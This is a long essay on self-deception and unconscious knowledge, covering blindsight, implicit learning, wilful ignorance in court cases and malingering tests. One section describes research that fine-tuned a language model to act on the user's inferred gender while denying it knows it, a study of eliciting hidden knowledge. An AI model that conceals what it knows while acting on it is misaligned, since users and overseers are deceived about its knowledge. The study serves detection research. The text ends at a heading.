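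So there can be good evidence for tacit knowledge that a speaker can't express. Neither Evans nor Davies thought such knowledge was a belief. Evans compared a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat only stops eating the food, but the person can also keep it away from a child or serve it to an enemy. Davies added that believers need the concepts that make up their belief. A four-year-old can follow a rule about verb phrases without having the concept of a verb phrase. This condition rarely rules out belief in self-deceivers, because they usually have the relevant concepts. Androvna, for example, understands cancer better than most people do.

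Evans's comparison is more useful because it allows for degrees. A state can guide one response, many responses or reasoning in general. Suppose something in Androvna registers her tumour. If it only makes her heart race when she hears the word "oncology", it is much like whatever in Hess's men registered the pupils. It has a better claim to be knowledge if it also leads her to write a will and turn down a two-year research post. It has the best claim if it combines with new information. For example, she might read that a new drug trial will take only patients diagnosed before June, and then find some unrelated reason to have a scan in May.

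### Learning rules without being able to state them

Psychologists have tried to produce unconscious knowledge in the laboratory, often with a method that Arthur Reber introduced in the 1960s. The experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by arrows and labels each arrow with a letter. Any route from the start to an exit spells a "grammatical" string, such as VTVTM. People memorise some of these strings without being told about any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings follow complex rules and asks them to sort new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. They typically get about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing, but can't state the rules.

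One experiment described in *Unconscious knowledge* also asked people how confident they were. When they said they were literally guessing, they still classified 65% of the strings correctly, and in general their confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy. The experiment had only ten participants, and their scores varied widely.

People in these experiments may not have learned the rules at all. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether people could recognise the pairs of letters from the training strings. They could, and this conscious knowledge seemed enough to explain how well they judged grammaticality. Someone who has noticed that T often follows V will do better than chance, but if asked for the rules, she will truthfully say that she doesn't know them.

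Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, turned this worry into a general requirement, the Information Criterion. An experimenter who claims that people are unaware of what they have learned must ask them about the information that actually improved their performance. The Sensitivity Criterion adds that the awareness test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Otherwise, people may do better on the task than on the awareness test only because the task draws out more of their conscious knowledge.

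They applied both criteria to an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. People pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. People got faster over 4,608 of these final trials and slowed down again when the experimenters changed the rules. They had clearly learned something, but nobody could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

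Shanks and St. John pointed out that trial 6 alone could help predict where the target would appear next. If the target appeared in one particular quarter on that trial, two of the quarters were each twice as likely as the other two to contain it next. Somebody who noticed this could speed up, but Lewicki would have counted them as unaware because they couldn't describe a whole sequence. The awareness test also lacked the screen, the keys and the quick rhythm of the task, any of which might have jogged participants' memory. Shanks and St. John reviewed several other lines of research and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

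Critics even had doubts about learning under general anaesthesia, where awareness might seem impossible. Kihlstrom and colleagues played pairs of related words to surgical patients about 67 times during their operations. The patients later showed no sign of remembering the pairs, but when they heard the first word of a pair, they were more likely than usual to come up with the second. Cork and colleagues repeated the study with a different anaesthetic and found no such effect. They also had to exclude three patients who consciously remembered the words.

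*Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* tested awareness in a better way, by asking people to pick the string that broke the pattern. Anyone who consciously knew which string was grammatical could have avoided it, but people were still quite likely to choose it. This happened even when the other string only broke a rule linking distant parts of the sequence, which knowledge of short chunks wouldn't reveal. The evidence for unconscious information is therefore stronger here than in Lewicki's experiment. But the information scores badly on the graded test, because people couldn't use it for what they were trying to do. It made some strings feel right, and people chose those strings even when they were trying to pick the wrong ones.

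### Seeing without knowing that one sees

Blindsight is the most famous apparent case of unconscious knowledge. Some people who lose part of the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, say they see nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field, yet they can answer questions about what is there. The first well-known patient was DB, whom Larry Weiskrantz and colleagues studied in the 1970s. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to guess where it was. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position, but he pointed to it much more accurately with his finger. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

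Researchers have studied a patient called GY even more closely. He lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight, and he says, "I've lost all the vision to my right." In some experiments he has identified the direction of a moving object in his blind field with almost perfect accuracy.

GY may know where things are moving without any awareness of them, but he may instead be weakly aware of them and cautious about reporting it. Phillips and Block (2016) discuss this difficulty, which psychologists call the problem of the criterion. Before people say "I saw something", they have to decide how strong an impression is strong enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blank screen gives someone an impression with an average strength of 1 and a faint light gives an average of 3, with some variation each time. If she says "yes" only when the strength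 passes 6, she will nearly always say that she saw nothing. But if the experimenter shows her two screens and makes her choose the one with the light, she can pick whichever gave the stronger impression, and she will usually be right. She could therefore be weakly aware of the light and still deny seeing it, because her standard for reporting it is cautious.

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that people with blindsight have degraded conscious vision that they don't always report. When Stoerig and Barth asked GY, a blindsight patient, to press a button if he saw a bright light, he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded over large parts of the same area. In another experiment, GY detected a flashing black circle at two places in his blind field on 98%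 and 97% of trials. He reported awareness on 65% and 62% of them, and said he was "seeing a lot".

Azzopardi and Cowey measured his standard directly, on a scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers are more cautious. It was about 2 when he had to say whether something was there, and about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. It also fell to about 0 when they told him to guess if he wasn't sure.

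Phillips thinks GY's remaining vision is so strange that GY has trouble recognising it as vision. GY has compared a moving object to "a black shadow moving on a black background". He seems to notice that something stands out, without seeing its colour or shape. In one experiment he told red from blue correctly 92% of the time. When he kept his eyes closed until the colour had appeared, his score fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This suggests that he had been relying on how strongly each colour caught his attention when it appeared. An experimenter who credited him with unconscious knowledge of colour would have broken the Information Criterion.

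### Replies to Phillips

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something in the blind field, but doubt that this awareness explains how well they perform. In one study, experimenters weakened the images on the patient GY's good side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side.

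Phillips replies that people can get the same score in different ways. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lamp that a traffic light means stop, but would describe the light differently from someone who sees red. GY might likewise have had different experiences on his two sides and used a different standard for each.

Michel and Lau respond by citing GY's bets. He was as willing to bet a lot on his answers on the blind side as on the sighted side, so he doesn't seem to have been generally cautious there. But his high bets on the blind side indicated less reliably which answers were right. He apparently knew that he did well on that side but couldn't tell when. This is good evidence that he had little awareness of the particular details he was using, though it doesn't show that he had none.

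Michel and Lau also question what a cautious standard means. A person may have a standard for what to report, but their visual system may also have a threshold that a signal must pass before it produces any experience. If GY's signals guide his choices but stay below that threshold, he will look like someone who has faint experiences and is reluctant to report them, and his answers alone can't distinguish the two cases. Phillips prefers to explain everything with a single standard because it is simpler. Michel and Lau reply that several visual illusions seem to change what people experience, yet the usual tests record this as a change in their standard for reporting.

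Another dispute concerns stationary objects. GY is better at choosing which of two intervals contained an object than his yes-or-no answers about whether one was there would predict. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in monkeys with damage to the same brain area. Phillips attributes GY's gap to an unstable standard for saying "yes", which makes him look less sensitive than he is. Michel and Lau suggest that the standard is unstable because he has no experience to base it on.

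Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, had a patient called SL rate her experience on a four-level scale instead of choosing between "seen" and "not seen". Phillips points out that when she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance. But when she had to say whether clearly different patterns were vertical or horizontal, she reported a brief glimpse on 60.5% of trials and was right on only 53% of those, which was also no better than chance. Michel and Lau note that she was at chance in four of the five tasks. Because she couldn't do those four tasks, her results on them can't show whether anyone could do them without awareness.

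Researchers still disagree about whether vision in blindsight is unconscious. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) presents weak conscious vision as a plausible explanation of blindsight without ruling out unconscious vision, while *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026) still treats blindsight as uniquely suited to separating conscious from unconscious vision.

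Persaud and Cowey showed GY a pattern in either the upper or the lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it was not. When the pattern was easy to detect, he wrongly named the part where it was 62% of the time. When asked where it was, he was right 64% of the time. He had information about the pattern but could hardly combine it with the instruction to name the other part. Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious. Phillips suggests that GY may have chosen the part with the stronger signal by habit and switched only when he was sure he had seen something. The graded test doesn't require us to settle this first, because on either account GY used the information for one kind of choice but hardly used it in his reasoning.

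A monkey called Helen could do much more, even though Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex. At first she seemed completely blind. Humphrey (2025) recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he began playing with her and offering her treats, and within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts. Vision guided many of her responses, so it is more natural to say that she knew where the obstacles were, but nobody could ask her whether she was aware of them.

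### Unconscious but not hidden

Even if GY's vision is entirely unconscious, he isn't deceiving himself. He has no motive to deny that he sees, and he has taken part in tests of his blind side for years. A brain injury explains the gap between what he says and what he can do. A language model might also contain information it can't express, even if its training never rewarded it for hiding that information. To show self-deception, we would also need evidence that a motive keeps the person from becoming aware of the truth. Doctors have suspected such a motive in hysterical blindness, where people say they can't see although nothing is wrong with their eyes or brain.

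Stich allowed for this difference. He was reluctant to call a state a belief if it was by nature inaccessible to awareness, but he thought it might count as one if something was actively blocking the person's access. The two kinds of gap should also vary with different things. GY's reports of awareness change with the contrast, speed and position of what he is looking at, whereas Androvna's awareness of her symptoms should depend on what they would mean for her.

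Bruce (1975), in *An Investigation of Self-Deception*, argues that if forces beyond self-deceivers' control prevent them from becoming conscious of the truth, they start to look genuinely ignorant. He thinks instead that they are conscious of the truth but, through their own efforts, never explicitly conscious of it, which roughly means that they never put it into words or picture it. If he is right, GY is a poor model for Androvna, because she would already be conscious that she is ill and would be taking care never to say so, even to herself.

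## Does acting on a truth, or avoiding it, show that one knows it?

If Dr Androvna takes care never to tell herself that she is ill, as Bruce would say, something has to guide that care. Suppose she reads her medical journals from cover to cover, apart from the articles on her own type of cancer. She weighs her patients but never herself, and she answers every call except the radiologist's. The argument from avoidance moves from behaviour like this to hidden knowledge:

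1. She avoids the evidence that she is ill, and hardly anything else.
2. To do this, something in her must pick out the damaging evidence before she has consciously taken it in.
3. Evidence is damaging because it points to the truth, so whatever picks it out must already have the truth to go by.
4. Information that guides her conduct in this way is knowledge, even if she isn't aware of it.

Van Leeuwen's example of the businesswoman who avoids her accountant is a short version of the same argument. Observers can easily overstate how selective such people are. Anyone who already suspects Androvna of self-deception will notice that she skipped the article on cancer but may not notice that she also skipped the one on gout.

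### The censor and the dragon

Jean-Paul Sartre used the argument against Sigmund Freud in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). In Freud's early theory, a censor stands between a person's unconscious wishes and their conscious mind and holds back the unacceptable ones. A patient can then sincerely deny a wish, because the censor has kept it from her. Sartre observed that the patient begins to resist when the psychoanalyst gets close to the truth. She may refuse to talk, invent dreams or stop coming. He argued that her conscious self can't be causing the resistance, since it doesn't know that the analyst is close. The repressed wish can't be causing it either, since on Freud's theory the wish is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which has to recognise the forbidden wish in order to stop it while letting hunger, thirst and respectable desires through. Sartre concluded that the censor must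 know the truth and also be working not to know it, so Freud had moved self-deception into a smaller part of the person without explaining it.

Simon Boag agrees that the censor requires an impossible account of the mind, but points out that Freud explicitly rejected the idea of several knowers in one person. Freud proposed that a single consciousness attends to different groups of thoughts at different times. This removes the second knower, but doesn't explain why the patient's attention turns away at just the right moment.

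A censor might need to know less than Sartre thought. An email filter can block most advertisements for fake watches without knowing what a watch is, because it checks for words that such advertisements tend to contain. Likewise, a mechanism that turned the patient's attention away from any thought that made her anxious would only need to detect the anxiety. Sartre could ask why a particular thought makes her anxious when others don't. She might unconsciously know that it is true, but she might also only suspect that it is, or similar thoughts might have upset her before.

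In a better-known version, *The Dragon In My Garage*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. When the visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, Sagan says that it floats. An infrared sensor won't help because the fire gives off no heat, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan concludes that a claim that no test could count against is worthless, however inspiring.

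In *Belief in Belief* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, drew a different lesson from the story. The owner has an excuse ready before anyone runs a test, so he must have an accurate model of the garage. If he really expected a dragon, he would be curious to see whether a carbon dioxide meter detected its breath. Yudkowsky borrows the phrase "belief in belief" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Roughly, the owner thinks it would be good to believe in the dragon, and can't admit to himself that he believes only that. It is enough that he expects to see what anyone would see in an ordinary garage, even if he has never thought the sentence "there is no dragon in my garage".

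A reader who commented on *Belief in Belief* objected that the owner doesn't need such a model to give these answers. He could follow a simple rule and say of any test that it won't work on this dragon. Another reader asked whether there was any result that the owner wouldn't have to excuse. There is none in the story, so his excuses can't show that he tells damaging tests from harmless ones. Someone who sincerely believed in a ghostly dragon would also expect every test to fail. But the owner mentions each ghostly property only when a test comes up, which does look suspicious.

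We could learn more by offering him a test that will seem to support the dragon for an ordinary reason. Suppose he has just run the car engine with the garage door shut, so a carbon dioxide meter will give a high reading. If he privately has an accurate picture of the garage, he should welcome the meter but make an excuse about the infrared sensor. If he follows the simple rule, he will dismiss both.

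### How much a suspicion explains

To recognise evidence that bears on a question, people need to know the question but not the answer. Androvna knows that a call from the radiologist may be about a tumour, whether or not she has one, so her suspicion, which Mele accepts she has, is reason enough not to answer the phone.

Lynch makes the same point in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* with a man called Burke, whose symptoms could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and usually fatal disease. Burke stays away from the doctor because, if he has the disease, he would rather not know. Lynch says it would be gratuitous to credit him with unconscious knowledge, since his suspicion and his wish not to know already explain what he does.

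A suspicion like Burke's should keep people away from the whole subject, including any good news, because they can't tell good news from bad until they look. They would need more information to avoid only the bad news when both kinds look the same from the outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellen, the failing biology student, has ten sealed quiz results, of which three are passes. She opens only three, and all three are passes. If she had no information about the results, the probability of this would be 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or 1 in 120. If she knew every result and wanted only good news, she would always open exactly those three. Her choice would then favour knowledge over complete ignorance by a ratio of 120 to 1.

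But Ellen might remember which quizzes had felt easy. If that feeling alone would lead her to pick the three passes one time in six, then picking them would be only six times as likely if she fully knew her results as if she had only hunches. In real life, people also seldom choose among identical envelopes. The email that Ellen left unread had "your class performance" in the subject line, so she could see what it was about without having any idea what it said.

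### The dog at the door

Avoidance may also be a habit that involves no view of the truth. Students of animal behaviour have long had to consider this possibility. In a 1986 book on deception, edited with Nicholas Thompson, the psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished four levels. At the lowest, an animal deceives by its appearance, as when a harmless fly looks like a wasp. At the second, a trigger sets off a fixed behaviour, as when some female fireflies answer the flashes of males of another species and eat the ones that come. At the third, an animal repeats what has worked before, and at the fourth, it plans to mislead.

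A dog wants the chair her owner is sitting in. She goes to the front door and whines, her owner gets up to let her out, and she runs back and takes the chair. She may have intended her owner to think she needed to go out. Or she may once have whined at the door for the usual reason, noticed the empty chair on her way back, and done the same thing ever since.

We can find out which by changing either the cue or its meaning while keeping the other the same. If the owner fits a dog flap, whining at the door no longer gives anyone a reason to get up. A dog with a habit will probably go on whining there for a while. A dog with a plan should try something else that would get her owner out of the chair, such as pushing an empty water bowl across the floor. Her first response matters because after a few successes with the bowl she could have a new habit.

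Ellen could have a habit too. If every message from her biology teacher has made her feel bad, and closing it has brought relief, she may have learned to skip emails with that teacher's name on them. People in Eriksen and Kuethe's experiment similarly learned to avoid words that had led to electric shocks. Suppose Ellen is also in the school play, and her drama teacher sends an email about Friday's show with the subject "your class performance". If those words alone put her off, she will skip this email as well.

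Suppose the biology department tells everyone that students in danger of failing will find a green slip in their lockers on Monday. Ellen usually goes to her locker every morning, but that Monday she stays away from it and carries all her books until the evening. No green slip has ever upset her before, so she is responding to what a slip would mean. This is good evidence that her avoidance isn't a habit. It doesn't show whether she knows she is failing, because a student who only suspected it would have just as much reason to avoid her locker.

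### Cheating on a heart test

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they couldn't stand it any longer. They then explained that people have one of two types of heart, that one type goes with a longer and healthier life, and that exercise affects cold tolerance differently for each type. They told some students that a healthy heart increased tolerance after exercise, and others that it reduced it. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

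Most of them kept their arms in longer if that was the healthy sign and took them out sooner if it wasn't. Only nine of the 38 admitted that they had tried to affect the result. Of those who denied it, about 60% concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. Tversky said at a colloquium, according to the Stanford University News Service, that people have to deny to themselves that they tried to influence the exam before they can infer that they are healthy.

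Habit can't explain this, because the water was equally cold for both groups and they differed only in what they thought it showed. But nobody had hidden that information from them, and most of them denied a different truth, that they had tried.

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students believed they hadn't tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that they tried, and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the second belief. Wanting a healthy heart, and thinking that a longer time would be a sign of one, is enough to make a student keep her arm in the water. She doesn't need to believe, at any level, that this is why she is doing it. Mele compares her to Ann, who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer, but who believes she is there only because she wants to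 practise law. Mele simply stipulates that Ann has no hidden belief about her real reason, but the story makes sense without one.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that this explanation attributes too much to motivation, because whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they lasted when they tried. But people can stand up straighter for a photo without registering how tall they were before. They only need to know which direction is better, and the students knew that.

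Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also have a mathematical model of why the students would bother to cheat on a test that couldn't change their hearts. It divides the mind into a mechanism that chooses actions and another that draws conclusions from them. The value of an action is

total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility is what the action is worth in itself. Diagnostic utility is the value of what the action seems to reveal about the person, and λ is the weight the person gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another ten seconds in the water causes a student 2 units of discomfort, a healthy heart is worth 10 units to her, and λ is 1. If the extra time raises her confidence that her heart is healthy from 50% to 80%, the news is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which outweighs the discomfort, so she stays in. If she realises that she stayed in for the sake of the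 result, her confidence should go back to 50%, leaving her with the discomfort and no gain.

The model explains why she would want to be unaware that she tried, and it fits the lower confidence of the students who admitted trying. It gives less support to hidden knowledge, because although the mechanism that chooses has to respond to how much the cold really hurts her, people respond to pain all the time without forming beliefs about their natural tolerance.

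In a later experiment on these denials, from *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated to get good news about the future quality of their skin, while their ratings of their own effort moved in the opposite direction. This seems to suggest that they were keeping track of their effort at some level, since we might expect the ratings to be unrelated to effort they had merely failed to notice. But the same wish could have produced both results separately. A woman who hopes that tolerance means good skin has a reason to hold out and also a reason to feel that holding out was easy.

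Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told some people that speed was a sign of high intelligence and others that it was a sign of low intelligence, then had them all track dots on a screen as fast as they could. People shifted their speed in the flattering direction when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave exact figures. This fits Mele's view, since people who don't know how far they have shifted can easily fail to notice that they have. Believers in hidden knowledge can say that exact figures make the truth too hard to keep out of mind.

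Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a more striking case, a man who seemed unaware of anything on his left after a stroke. The experimenters asked him to say whether a target was present. When there was no target, he said so slowly and tentatively, as people do when they have searched and found nothing. When there was a target on his left, he also said there was none, but as quickly as he reported targets on his right. The response times for the two kinds of denial hardly overlapped. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that he had noticed the target on his left and realised there was no point in looking elsewhere.

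His denials depended on the thing he denied, so he must have had some information about the target. But he may not have drawn any conclusion from that information, because a target on the left might just have cut his search short. There is also no sign of a motive, just as there is none in blindsight.

### What courts count as knowledge

Criminal courts often have to decide whether someone knew something they took care not to find out. Many offences require knowledge, so people who expect trouble have a reason to stay ignorant.

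In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Tijuana offered Jewell $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat. Jewell testified that he had seen the compartment but didn't know what was in it. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he thought there was probably something illegal in the car and had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. Those places did not include the compartment.

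The appeal court upheld Jewell's conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. It held that a person can act "knowingly" if they are aware of a high probability that something is so. Anthony Kennedy, then an appeal judge, dissented because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability that there were drugs, or that they must acquit him if he actually believed there were none.

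The Supreme Court set out two conditions for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer found no infringement. The Court held that a jury could conclude that Pentalpha had blinded itself to SEB's patent. It contrasted such defendants with reckless ones, who merely know of a substantial and unjustified risk, and with negligent ones, who should have known of the risk but didn't.

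Pentalpha's avoidance was very selective, since it paid for a search but held back the one fact most likely to make the search succeed. The Court still didn't need to find that anyone there knew about the patent. In both cases the judges let high suspicion plus avoidance take the place of knowledge because they thought it deserved similar treatment. A guilty verdict on this basis is therefore weak evidence that the defendant secretly knew. The Court's first condition also requires more than the kind of suspicion Burke might have. If believing something means being more than 50% confident of it, as Mele suggests, a defendant who thinks a fact is highly probable already believes it.

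### Is wilful ignorance a kind of self-deception?

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that a friend had warned him never to accept an invitation to inspect a certain concentration camp. Speer said he asked nobody about it because he didn't want to know what was happening there. People dispute whether he knew so little, and someone who did know would have good reason to tell this story. Lynch accepts his account for the sake of argument.

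The philosopher Kathie Jenni uses Speer as an example of self-deception. The psychologist Albert Bandura likewise says that genuine self-deceivers avoid doing things when they have an inkling that these might reveal what they don't want to know. Lynch thinks they are confusing self-deception with wilful ignorance. For Lynch, people are wilfully ignorant of a truth if they have good grounds to suspect it, could find out without unreasonable effort, ought to find out (or arguably ought to), and avoid doing so because they don't want to know. They can't already believe the truth, or they wouldn't be ignorant of it. They also can't be confident that it is false, because then they would have nothing to avoid finding out.

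This makes wilful ignorance unlike self-deception in several ways. Speer's suspicion could be exactly what his evidence supported, whereas self-deceivers give their evidence less weight than it deserves. He could be fully aware that he was choosing not to know, but self-deception ends once people are fully aware of it. He might also have no false belief, and Lynch thinks deceiving someone means causing them to have a false belief, or at least more confidence in a falsehood.

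Another philosopher, Michael P. Lynch, defines deception more broadly, as preventing someone from grasping the truth. By that definition, Speer did deceive himself. Kevin Lynch, who wrote the article on wilful ignorance, objects that the definition is too broad. He gives the example of the American embassy staff in Saigon at the end of the Vietnam War, who presumably destroyed their sensitive papers before the communist forces arrived. This kept the communists from learning what was in the papers, but it was hardly deception.

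Wilful ignorance and self-deception tend to produce different behaviour, so the distinction is useful even if we don't care which cases count as "self-deception". Wilfully ignorant people keep away from evidence they haven't seen, while self-deceivers more often explain away evidence they have. The same person can go from one to the other. Speer would have moved from wilful ignorance to self-deception if he had told himself that his friend was easily shocked, or that whatever the friend had seen must have been an isolated incident, and had then stopped worrying.

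Ellen is hard to classify. She avoids the news as a wilfully ignorant student would, but she also says that she knows she got everything right. If she means it, she is too confident to be wilfully ignorant in Lynch's sense. If she only suspects that she is failing, her statement is false about both her state of mind and her grades.

### A model that uses what it denies

Researchers can train a language model so that its conduct conflicts with its denials, and they know exactly how they trained it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained it further on 500 questions that users might ask about themselves, on subjects such as health and lifestyle. One version saw only answers suited to women, and another saw only answers suited to men. Neither the questions nor the answers stated the user's gender,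 so the model had to infer it from the pattern. The researchers added examples in which the model is asked directly for the user's gender and replies that it doesn't know. They also added ten times as many unrelated conversations, so that the secret wouldn't leave unnaturally obvious traces inside the model.

The researchers then gave the retrained model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender and nothing in the question revealed it. The original model did about as well as guessing. The retrained model did much better, scoring close to what the original achieved when the researchers stated the gender in the prompt. But it had been trained to say, when asked outright, that it had no information about the user's gender.

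Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the secret and is aware of it. The scores show that its training affects the right answers, but a model could get the same scores by favouring advice for women on every subject, without representing anything about the user. Changing the cue would help distinguish these possibilities too. If a user asked what health checks her brother should have, a model that had only learned to favour advice for women might suggest a cervical smear. A model that represented the user as a woman should give advice suitable for a man, and return to advice for women when she asked about herself. Even a model that did this might not hold anything like a belief, which researchers can also investigate through its activations.

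The model's denials also have a different origin from Ellen's. She has a reason to dread the truth about her grades, whereas the researchers directly trained the model to give its denials, in the same round of training that taught it to use the secret.

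## When can wrong answers prove that the right answer is known?

To judge what Ellen's unread email shows, we need to know how often a student who knew nothing would have left it unread, and we can only estimate that roughly. On some tests, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how often someone who knew nothing would get a given result. Suppose a man says an accident has left him completely deaf. An audiologist flashes a lamp twice and sounds a loud tone during one of the flashes, chosen by coin toss. She asks him which flash came with the tone. He says he has no idea, so she tells him to guess, and they repeat this 100 times.

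Psychologists call this a forced-choice test, because he has to pick one of the options even if he says he doesn't know. If he hears nothing, he should be right about 50 times. If he is right only 20 times, he almost certainly detected the tone, because he couldn't have avoided it so consistently without some sign of where it was.

### What a guesser would score

He chose the wrong flash in 80 of the 100 trials, so someone who always gave the opposite answer would have been right 80 times. Getting 80 out of 100 right clearly requires information about the tone, and getting 80 wrong requires just as much.

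Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply a standard formula to hearing tests of this kind. If someone guesses on n questions, with a probability p of being right on each, the probability of exactly k right answers is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For someone guessing on 100 questions with two options each, p is 1/2, and the probability of exactly 35 right answers is about 0.0009. A tester who finds 35 suspicious would find any lower score more suspicious, so the relevant probability is that of scoring 35 or lower, which is about 0.0018, or 1 in 570. A guesser scores 40 or lower about 3% of the time, and 45 or lower about 18% of the time.

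Steffens and colleagues treat a score as too low to come from guessing if the probability of exactly that score is 5% or less, without adding the probabilities of lower scores. On this test the probability of exactly 45 is 4.8%, so 45 would be too low under their rule, although nearly one guesser in five scores 45 or lower.

The figure of 0.002 is only the probability that a guesser would score this low. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability that a person who hears the tone would do so. If he picks the right flash 35% of the time on average, he will score 35 or lower in slightly more than half of all tests, so such a score is roughly 300 times as likely from him as from a guesser.

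The method gets weaker as the number of options grows. With two options, a guesser gets five questions in a row wrong only 3% of the time. With ten options, a guesser gets each question wrong 90% of the time, so it takes 29 wrong answers in a row before the probability of such a run by guessing falls below 5%.

### Feigned deafness and memory loss

The psychologist Loren Pankratz and colleagues published a forced-choice test for doubtful cases of deafness in 1975. Pankratz adapted the method to memory loss in 1983, and a version for loss of feeling followed in 1987. Clinicians call these symptom validity tests and use them mainly to look for malingering, the faking or exaggerating of symptoms for an outside reward such as compensation or a lighter sentence.

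Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, describe a patient whom the psychologists Hiscock and Hiscock suspected of feigning memory loss. He had to memorise a five-digit number and, after a delay, pick it out from a pair. The delay was five seconds for the first 24 trials, ten seconds for the next 24 and fifteen for the last 24. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance in the first block and below chance in the other two. He seems to have expected that someone with a bad memory would do worse after a longer delay, and to have exaggerated the effect.

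The same expectation may explain why, on two of the three memory tests in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009), the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores than the sections that seemed easier. The study covered 1,032 people who reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain, and whom a private practice had examined for legal purposes. The third test, the Test of Memory Malingering, produced the fewest below-chance scores. Using several tests produced more below-chance scores than using one, although some of that increase would occur among honest guessers too. Someone with a 5% risk of a falsely suspicious score on each of three independent tests has a 14% risk of at least one.

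According to Orthey and colleagues, the test correctly identifies 40% to 60% of people who are feigning in laboratory studies, and about 95% of people who aren't. If half of the feigners score below chance and 5% of the others do, a below-chance score has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of feigning. A stricter cut-off, such as 35 out of 100, catches fewer feigners but makes false accusations much rarer. False accusations should be rarer still in practice, because the tests are so easy that most people with real memory problems score well above chance.

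Outside the laboratory, the test catches fewer people. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), which applies the method to language models, notes that below-chance scores are rare even among malingerers, although on a two-choice test such a score is a near-certain sign that someone deliberately reversed their answers. Clinicians therefore mostly rely on a more lenient standard. In the Test of Memory Malingering, as described in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, the examinee sees 50 line drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. Guessing would give about 25, and a score of 18 or lower would be significantly below chance, but clinicians become suspicious at 45.

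The cut-off of 45 works because malingerers often underestimate how well people with real impairments can do. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* recounts how the psychologist André Rey used this idea in the mid-twentieth century, with tasks so simple that even patients with serious brain damage could do them reasonably well. But a score of 40 doesn't show that the examinee knew the ten answers he got wrong. He may have been tired or not trying, or had an unusually bad memory.

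*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) classified 24.4% of 1,300 examinees as malingering because they scored beyond the cut-off on at least three scales, some of them from a personality questionnaire. The study calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering, but it based its own figure on this weaker three-scale standard. It also didn't separate malingerers from people with disorders in which patients exaggerate without intending to deceive anyone, so the 24.4% could include people who believed what they told the examiner.

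### People who aim for chance

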